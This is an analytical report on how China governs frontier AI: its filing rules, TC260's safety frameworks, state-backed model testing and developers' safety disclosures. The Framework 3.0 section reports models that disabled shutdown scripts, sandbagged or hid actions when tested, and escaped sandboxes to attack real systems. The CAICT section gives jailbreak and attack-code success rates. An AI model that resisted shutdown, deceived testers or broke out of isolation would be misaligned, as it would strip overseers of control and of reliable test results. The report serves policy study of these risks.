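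MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) points out that China's rules will extend beyond content moderation and training data to systems that act on their own if it adopts the standard. Standard setters had just published separate draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. They also produced a 90-page report on agent safety that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. CNA reported in September that drafting of the mandatory standard had begun, but nobody has to comply until the authorities issue it and it takes effect.

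| Measure | Legal force | Who has duties under it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| Generative AI service standard (2025) | Recommended, but necessary in practice for filing | The same providers |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Part of a binding law | The state, with no new duties for developers |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Policy guidance | Government agencies |
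| Agent safety standard | Draft; mandatory once in force | Providers of agents to the public |

### Whether any duty depends on a model's capability

Chinese rules impose duties for reasons other than a model's capabilities. The Interim Measures apply because a service could influence public opinion. The agent policy is based on the setting in which people use an agent, and the planned standard covers agents offered to the public. Under a capability-based rule, if tests showed that a model could break into a well-defended network without human help, its developer might have to secure the weights, inform a regulator or delay the release, even if the public could not use the model.

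Newer rules follow the same pattern. In April 2026 five departments issued regulations on human-like AI services, which require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Concordia AI reports that the regulations also ban virtual partner services for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. These duties are binding but depend on the kind of service and who uses it, so they would cover a weak model sold as a virtual girlfriend but not a far stronger one sold as a coding tool.

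A TC260 technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for the national standard, told developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication, malware and chemical or biological weapons. It did not elaborate on these risks or specify tests for them. Bit Wise found that the drafters removed the passage from the draft national standard, and the final version does not include it either. These risks now appear mainly in non-binding texts such as the AI Safety Governance Framework.

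The standard doesn't require providers to test their models with questions about making weapons. A cautious provider could include such questions under two of the standard's listed risks, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" and harm to another person's physical health, and a regulator might ask it to. But the test would measure only how often the model gives unacceptable answers, not how much the model could help an attacker who got past its refusals.

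Regulators can also go beyond the written rules to make a company address a cyber risk. In summer 2026, during a campaign to clean up AI applications, the CAC required MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code, according to Sheehan. The order concerned what MiniMax's product would generate and did not create a general duty for developers whose models reach a certain level of hacking skill.

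The claim that China's binding rules govern applications therefore holds for the measures described here, leaving aside draft export controls, which deal with transfers abroad. Officials are nonetheless worried about capabilities. CNA reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated computing environments for training or testing AI) and attack real systems. A model could escape long before its developer had a public service to file.

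### How quickly the filing system could take on cyber risks

Sheehan argues that China could deal with dangerous hacking abilities about as smoothly as any country, because developers already submit tests to the CAC and give it access before launch. He expects the agency to add cyber tests. If a Chinese developer suddenly reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, he expects the operators of government systems and critical infrastructure to get access first so that they could fix weaknesses, followed by selected companies and later the public.

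He contrasts this with the United States, where from April to July 2026 officials seemed unsure whether the Commerce Department, its testing centre CAISI or the National Security Agency was in charge. But the US government did respond to what models could do. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by ChinaTalk, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". China's procedure was clearer, but it did not cover the capabilities that had alarmed US officials.

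The MiniMax order supports Sheehan's view. So does CNCERT/CC's role in drafting the generative AI and agent standards, which brings cyber specialists into the work. Regulators wouldn't have to set up a new agency or persuade companies to talk to them. They could probably demand a cyber test for a large developer's new hosted service within weeks.

A useful test would be harder to carry out. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and took part in the same discussion, said Mythos-level models had gained the ability to complete projects of 10, 20 or 50 steps over hours or weeks. A bank of 2,000 questions cannot measure that ability. Testers would need realistic networks for the model to attack, enough computing power to run it for a long time, and people who could judge the results. A provincial office that mainly checks political answers is unlikely to have all of these.

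Adding cyber tests would also leave the filing system's other gaps open. Regulators might not see an upgrade to a registered model family, or a model that a company uses only internally. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised the possibility of a developer simply publishing a much stronger model. Sheehan thought this unlikely, but he agreed that the regulation as written does not require cyber tests.

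Regulators may have little time. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of 2026, and the US think tank IAPS expected this by February 2027. Sheehan was predicting what the CAC would do. To meet the readiness standard, the agency would have to introduce cyber tests before such a model appears, and extend them to updates and to models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

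### Whether a general AI law has advanced

A general AI law could create capability-based duties, but China has made little visible progress towards one. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans included preparing a draft AI law for the national legislature. The 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI, which AI Safety in China described as an apparent step back.

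Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, disputes that the effort has stalled. She argues that China is first updating existing laws and adding small, targeted rules, and will eventually build towards comprehensive legislation. The Cybersecurity Law amendment and the rules on human-like services fit her description. The legal guide publisher Chambers gives a similar account and adds that China is still studying unified legislation.

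The State Council's 2026 plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also mentioned legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI, so faster progress need not mean a single AI law.

Scholars have written the complete drafts now under discussion. A group based at Nanjing University produced the third of these "model laws" in 2026, and Concordia AI was still covering expert drafts in October. The drafts have no legal force, but the scholars who wrote them advise on policy. Zhang and Zhou Hui, who led the two earlier drafts, co-wrote the *Science* article, which warned that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks", suggested a more cautious approach to frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to provide more transparent evidence of their safety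 measures.

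## Official guidance and state-backed testing for frontier risks

On 14 September 2026, TC260, the committee that wrote the content tests for filing, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is voluntary, but it covers many dangers that the binding rules leave out, including models that deceive testers, resist shutdown or attack other computers. State-affiliated institutes also test Chinese models. One judged in 2025 that most of the coding models it examined had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but it did not reveal which models did worst.

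### What Framework 3.0 covers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes.

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities | False answers, poisoned training data, models that deceive evaluators |
| Application | People using or misusing AI, and agents acting for them | Agents with excessive permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
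| Secondary | AI's wider effects | Disruption of society, the environment and ethics; AI escaping human control |

One incident can fall into all three classes. For example, a model might break out of a sandbox to improve its test score and then attack another company's servers. The model's tendency to break rules is an inherent risk, and the attack is an application risk. If nobody can stop the model, that loss of control is a secondary risk.

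TC260 describes cases of this kind in a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, attributing them to industry reports without naming any model or developer. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after users told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models also exploited flaws in their test environments to get out and break into real systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes models harder to control or interrupt and casts doubt on safety test results. Unreliable test results are a problem for China's own filing system, which relies on how a model answers when tested.

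In its entry on safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises closed models because the developer alone decides the safeguards and outsiders find it hard to audit them, and open models because users can strip the safeguards out. On cyberattacks, it warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may decide on its own to attack another system, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail against AI. It adds in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

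Regulators are supposed to match safeguards to the grade of a risk, which depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. OhmyNews describes five grades and says more detailed rules will follow for each industry. Of the three criteria, only the level of intelligence concerns what the model can do. A very capable model that a developer uses only in-house would rate high on intelligence but low on scale, so whether it got strict safeguards would depend on how regulators combined the criteria.

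The appendix on agents is more practical. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. An engineer can check most of these controls without knowing the model's goals. However, they offer less protection against an agent that can find a flaw in the system enforcing them, as the models in TC260's examples did.

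### Legal force, thresholds and duties

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is guidance, not compulsory law. He said regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and he expected companies that follow it to win more trust from customers. ETV Bharat reported that Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, also said the framework sets out recommendations.

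The framework could matter in practice as the yardstick Wen describes, because the CAC guided its drafting and also decides whether to accept filings. An official who wanted a developer to limit an agent's permissions could point to it. But the framework's principles and its entries on model behaviour contain no deadlines or measurable thresholds. They do not specify, for example, how often a model may deceive its testers before the developer has to delay a release.

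The framework divides responsibility among types of organisation, with separate guidelines for those who develop models, those who build applications, those who run them and those who use them. According to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, companies are to build safety into a product from design to withdrawal, while government departments improve rules, standards and monitoring. The report mentions no specific task with a deadline for any agency or company.

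In its framework, TC260 repeats the official line that development and security deserve equal weight, but in the same paragraph it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that leave companies room to make and correct mistakes. It also calls for prompt action against risks to national security or human survival, and for research into shared international norms for catastrophic risks. A developer could cite the framework to support either releasing quickly or waiting.

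### How the three versions differ

TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. The second version kept the structure of the first but divided risks into finer categories and introduced the grading principles, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The table draws on a Reuters article in The Straits Times for loss of control in the first two versions, on Sheehan and Singer for misuse and emergency controls, and on TC260's text for version 3.0.

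| Version | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Less detailed than in 2.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (2025) | Terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; developers should keep sensitive data on these out of training | The same scenario could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
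| 3.0 (2026) | A separate category for cyberattacks, including those that agents begin themselves | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping isolation |

In 2024 TC260 said loss of control "could not be ruled out" for future AI. Two years later it described incidents that had already happened. Most of these incidents were too recent for the 2024 version to include, so the change shows that TC260 follows the field closely. It is weaker evidence that officials have become more willing to restrict developers.

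Some of the proposed countermeasures do not fully address the risks they accompany. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss risks from models with open weights. In it, TC260 warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and proposed strengthening assessments of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Such assessments might catch a defect that thousands of derivatives inherit, but they would not stop a criminal from retraining a model without defects for malicious use.

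In November 2025, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals increasingly prominent. It appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI. The newsletter suggests that the white paper singled out chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

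### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has published the most informative state-backed results on misuse. In July 2025 it graded 15 open-source coding models, including nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese.

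CAICT had the models write programs from descriptions, rewrite existing code, and explain code. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It then placed each model in one of four grades.

| Grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Writing programs from a description was the most dangerous task. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

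The first of these figures is more useful than an ordinary refusal rate because it measures whether a beginner ends up with something that works. But to measure how much the models helped, CAICT would also need to know how often similar beginners succeed with only a search engine. Neither newsletter reports such a comparison. The overall grades are harder to interpret because they seem to combine malfunctions with misuse, so a model might earn a medium grade either for writing sloppy code or for writing effective malware.

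CAICT anonymised most of its results, including which models it rated high risk. However, the published totals show that only four models received the two better grades. Alibaba had nine models in the test, so at least five of them must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals do not show whether any DeepSeek or Zhipu models were rated medium or high risk, because either company's models could all be among the best four. A customer choosing between two of Alibaba's Qwen models could not tell from the totals which was safer.

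Anonymity also weakens other findings in CAICT's November 2025 report. It found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled (a 200% rise) when testers tried to manipulate it. ChinAI gives neither the model's name nor the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. It found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning processes and called this a new type of content security risk, which is closer to what the filing rules cover than to weapons or hacking risks.

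### The 2026 round and the lack of penalties

CAICT started its safety benchmark in April 2024, with topics that included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update in early 2025 covered only hallucinations, or false answers, but CAICT also ran detailed tests of coding models. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding recalled that he first took the update as a sign that the tests were getting narrower. He later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests. Of three Chinese safety benchmarks he reviewed, he thought CAICT's stood out for its regular updates.

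CAICT invited companies to register products for its 2026 tests, planned for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme again includes the safety of coding models, but also covers AI smartphones, development platforms, agents that automate security work, and the share of coding that AI can do on its own. A certificate could therefore be for a smartphone, which would help little in judging whether a frontier model can assist an attacker.

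Companies choose whether to register for the 2026 round, which may bias the results if developers that expect poor grades stay away. CAICT could avoid this problem for open-weight models by downloading and testing them without an invitation, but it can access hosted models only as an ordinary user unless the developer gives it more access.

Neither newsletter mentions a penalty for a poor grade. The filing documents do not include a CAICT grade, so a developer could in principle receive a high-risk rating from CAICT and still get its chatbot accepted by the CAC. An anonymous grade also does not damage a company's reputation. Developers might still improve their models if CAICT privately tells them what it found, but outsiders could detect the improvements only by testing successive versions of the same model.

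CAICT gives less priority to the most extreme risks. In its November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which AI Safety in China found surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

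That ranking came ten months before Framework 3.0 described models that had resisted shutdown and escaped from tests, so CAICT might rank loss of control higher today. By January 2026, CAICT was already warning that AI safety is harder to test than traditional cybersecurity and data security.

### The industry ministry's new benchmark

In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, a second institute under the industry ministry, began building another benchmark. It sought help from companies and experts, saying that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre planned to combine automated attacks and stress tests with human review.

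The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It is also meant to test for jailbreaks, which would improve on the simple questions companies use for filing. But it is planned to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI services, and Chen does not report whether the risks themselves are the same. If they are, developers will get a better test of risks they already have to check, but still no test of whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network.

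Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the CAC, told CCTV in September 2026 that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. His centre helped draft Framework 3.0. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft it, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators, though Wang's remarks suggest that parts of such a system do not yet exist.

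Responsibility is also split. The CAC can delay a public chatbot's launch, but its filing tests mainly concern content. CAICT has tested models' ability to write attack code, but it belongs to a different ministry and has no comparable power over launches. China could make a misuse test by CAICT or another qualified institute a condition of filing. Evidence of dangerous capabilities could then delay a launch, at least for hosted services.

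### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

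The association mainly represents China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. As of June 2025, it did not test models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The American and British institutes do, including for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Several of the association's members, however, run their own evaluations. Some of these check for answers that could damage China's image, and others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

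With a network, the government did not have to choose one institute over its rivals, but no member is clearly responsible for examining every frontier model before release. When Moonshot or DeepSeek launches a model, each institute can assume that another will examine it.

The association may matter most as a channel to political leaders. Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi Jinping already showed signs of its influence, though they also judged that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. Concern about loss of control has therefore reached China's top leader, whether or not the association was responsible.

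### Do the frameworks lead to binding rules?

Sheehan and Singer read the frameworks as a preview of regulation. They compare version 2.0 with the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. What happened after version 1.0 gives this prediction some support. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 several of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force.

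On the other reading, the frameworks let officials show concern while developers carry on as before. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who led one of the draft AI laws, has said China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, she said regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

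The fate of individual proposals is better evidence than either general argument.

| Proposal | Version | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 1.0 | Standards in force by October 2025 |
| Grading risks by scenario, intelligence and scale | 2.0 | TC260 invited organisations to draft a standard ten days later; version 3.0 still presents the grading as principles |
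| Keeping weapons data out of training | 2.0 | Weapons are not among the 31 risks in the national standard for generative AI |
| Emergency stops for AI out of control | 2.0 | The May 2026 agent policy calls for better tools to block improper behaviour, but does not bind developers |
| Limits on agents' identity and permissions | 3.0 | A mandatory standard on agent safety was already in preparation |

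Labelling is the clearest evidence for the first reading, but it is also the easiest case because it helps the authorities control online content. Sheehan and Singer call content control the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. Rules on weapons or loss of control may not follow as quickly.

The lack of a weapons rule in the national standard fits the second reading, but the timing makes it weaker evidence. A draft of the standard was already circulating in 2024, a year before TC260 published version 2.0, so the drafters had little chance to adopt version 2.0's proposals. A revision that still left weapons out would be stronger evidence of inaction. However, the drafters did know about weapons risks, because they had removed an earlier passage that mentioned them.

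Neither reading fits agents well. The agent policy and the decision to draft a mandatory standard both came before version 3.0, so TC260 was partly setting out a direction that regulators had already chosen. This makes binding limits on agents' permissions fairly likely, and they would apply to dangers well beyond forbidden content.

The record so far suggests that the frameworks are a reasonable guide to future rules for content and AI products, but a poor one for dangerous capabilities in the models themselves. TC260's grading system could change this, because level of intelligence is one of its three criteria, but only if the finished standard defines that level with measurable tests and attaches duties to it, such as delaying a release or securing the weights. The agent standard should show sooner whether this is changing. If it requires testers to confirm that a person can interrupt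 an agent that is trying to keep working, it will turn one of the warnings in version 3.0 into a binding rule.

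## What developers promise, do and publish

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so such testing depends largely on their own promises and policies. Seventeen Chinese companies have promised to red-team their models. But the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 releases from nine leading developers and found published safety results for only 31, of which only nine had results by launch. Companies certainly run some content tests that they do not publish, but it is much less clear whether they also run private tests of how much their models could help with hacking or biological weapons.

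### The Chinese and Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese frontier developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. That December, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance had drawn up under the industry ministry's guidance. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) cites shared wording as reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

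| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about models' capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Internal structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Red lines, with steps to take if a model crosses them | Yes, the core of the text | No |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
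| Safety measures for open-source projects | No specific line | Yes |

The lack of red lines is the most important difference. Suppose red-teamers find that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. A company that had kept its Seoul promise would already have decided whether that result was acceptable and what to do about it. A company that had signed only the Chinese text could release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to look for the danger. Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI.

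Companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) also promised to set up safety and risk management teams. In July 2025, CAICT and several partners announced an expanded version that also covered preventing frontier risks, according to the Chinese security site Secrss (2025). CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to implement it. The same month, DeepSeek and other signatories described how they had carried out the original pledge. Such descriptions are a start, but they can omit how the models performed.

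By the deadline of February 2025, Zhipu had given no evidence of carrying out its Seoul promises in any of five key areas, according to an accountability tracker cited in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). The company nonetheless said in its stock market prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked for published safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all signed the Chinese pledge, had none by June 2026. Tencent, another signatory, has described its own safety framework, but the description does not mention dangerous capabilities or thresholds. No signatory has clearly published a framework of the kind the Seoul text called for.

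Of the six Western companies in the index, all but the French developer Mistral had published one. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

### A Chinese framework with warning and stop thresholds

China has a detailed framework with thresholds, but no company wrote it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets a "yellow line" as an early warning of severe risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and a "red line" where the two organisations consider the risk unacceptable.

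| Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Below the yellow line | Release it and keep monitoring it |
| Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use it |
| Above the red line | Suspend its release, its development or both |

A model's position depends on what it can do, where people use it and who might cause harm with it. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks might fall between the lines if its developer offers it only to vetted security firms. The same model might cross the red line if the developer released its weights for download, because criminals could use it and the developer could not withdraw it. The framework therefore suits Chinese developers well, since many of them offer the same model in both ways.

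The laboratory tested models against these thresholds in 2025. It found none above a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The tests predate all of the 2026 flagship models.

None of the nine commercial developers has announced that it applies the Shanghai framework. Z.ai came closest to its approach in August 2026, when it released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's cyber abilities. But Inferential Gap criticised the company for indicating in advance that it would publish the weights two weeks after launch. Under the framework, it would publish the weights only if the test results supported doing so.

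### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis published its study of Chinese disclosure in October 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the study covered models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Russian news site SecurityLab gave further figures.

| | Releases | Share of all releases |
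|---|---|---|
| All releases examined | 857 | 100% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |

These numbers leave six results whose timing is unclear and 13 releases that presumably came with some safety information but no result specific enough to count.

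The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each appeared and whether its weights were available, according to the news site Arab48. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model's harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. For example, "this model refused 97% of harmful requests" would count, but "we red-teamed this model" would not.

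A single refusal test is enough to count as one of the 31 results, which is a fairly low bar. Of the nine disclosures available by launch, only four described how safely the model behaved, and only three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Treating all 31 results as thorough safety reports would therefore overstate what companies have published.

In another respect, the method makes disclosure look rarer than it is, because SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's results to its smaller or modified versions. If a developer published thorough tests of one flagship and released nine small variants without separate results, only one of its ten releases, or 10%, would count. A rival that released an equally well-tested flagship and no variants would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently.

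Separate tests of variants are still useful, since a smaller or retrained version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. But a small model can usually do less damage, so a missing test for a Qwen model that fits on a phone is much less worrying than one for Alibaba's best model. The sample also includes models from 2021 and 2022, long before chatbots could help much with a cyberattack. The 3.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Chinese developers publish tests of their strongest current models.

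SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models are among the most capable, and they are recent, so the lack of results is harder to attribute to old releases.

Late publication also matters because outsiders can miss the chance to use safety results to influence whether a model's weights are released. Among the 16 results published after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349 days. According to Inferential Gap, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model became available through its hosted services. With the median delay, outsiders would have seen the safety results about a month after the weights were published. A company may have had its results before it published them.

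SemiAnalysis's most informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The finding holds however variants are counted, because a single such model from any of the nine companies would have disproved it. The standard is strict, since a developer with excellent cyber tests but no biological ones would fail it. GLM-5.3 came closest to meeting it.

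### Unpublished tests and the missing US comparison

A company may run tests without publishing the results, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. This clearly happens with content tests, since hardly any of the results that companies submit to regulators when they file a service become public. For many hosted models among the 813 releases, a lack of disclosure therefore cannot mean that the company ran no tests at all.

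The same reasoning does not work for hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, because companies can complete a filing without testing for any of them. Developers might run such tests for their own reasons, and larger ones have the staff to do so, but neither the filing system nor the published record gives outsiders much reason to assume that they have.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models, but these are not comparable with the 3.6%, which covers every kind of release. Google, for example, also publishes open-weight models in several sizes, and the same counting rules could lower its share. A fair comparison would cover only flagship models from each country over the same period and check which results were public by launch. The three US leaders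 would probably do much better than the Chinese developers, but the study does not show by how much.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares companies across countries. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas against fixed standards.

The reviewers graded risk assessment on dangerous-capability tests, independent testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. They graded current harms on safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. They graded existential safety on plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

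| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
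| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, but its table lists a C. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Poor safety practice is not limited to China. One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI and Mistral. xAI has published a safety framework, which Z.ai and Alibaba have not, but reviewers found that its procedures did not link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Still, the top four companies are all American-owned, and the best Chinese score, 0.88, was well below Meta's 1.32 and about a third of Anthropic's 2.66.

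The gap between Chinese and leading US companies is widest in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies failed and reviewers found little or nothing to assess. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba were only slightly behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta, which lost marks for child-safety problems. Reviewers thought Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than expected. A company can evidently train a model to behave fairly well on ordinary tests while publishing very little about what an attacker could do with it.

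In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw promising signs that some of the lower-placed companies could narrow the gap. Since then, Z.ai has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba has stayed at D-. OpenAI and xAI also fell, and Meta rose. Changes this small are weak evidence that the companies' practices changed, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions.

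The grades also depend heavily on what companies make public. The institute could not verify their claims, and it acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It sent every company a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps. The five companies that replied, including Z.ai, all ranked above the four that did not, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Not replying may have lowered those four companies' grades, or companies with little to report may have seen no point in replying.

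The reviewers used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they did not consider GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. They also did not grade Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax or StepFun.

A Chinese developer that matched the US leaders would still not be ready. None of the nine companies had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model's help. OpenAI indicated that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. According to the reviewers, even the best safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards.

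### Safety work inside the companies

Z.ai and Alibaba both have dedicated safety teams, which led the institute's reviewers to raise their framework grades slightly. At Alibaba, one team works on the Qwen models and another on the company's wider security. ByteDance has also set up a new safety department. A safety team is a better sign than a general statement of principle, but it may spend most of its time on content compliance, and a count of its staff would not show whether it can delay a launch.

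DeepSeek has published useful safety results for some models and none for others. Its general statements about safety work don't link results to particular releases. But according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. This is fairly credible evidence that DeepSeek ran real tests, since a company has little reason to invent a result that makes it look worse than its rivals.

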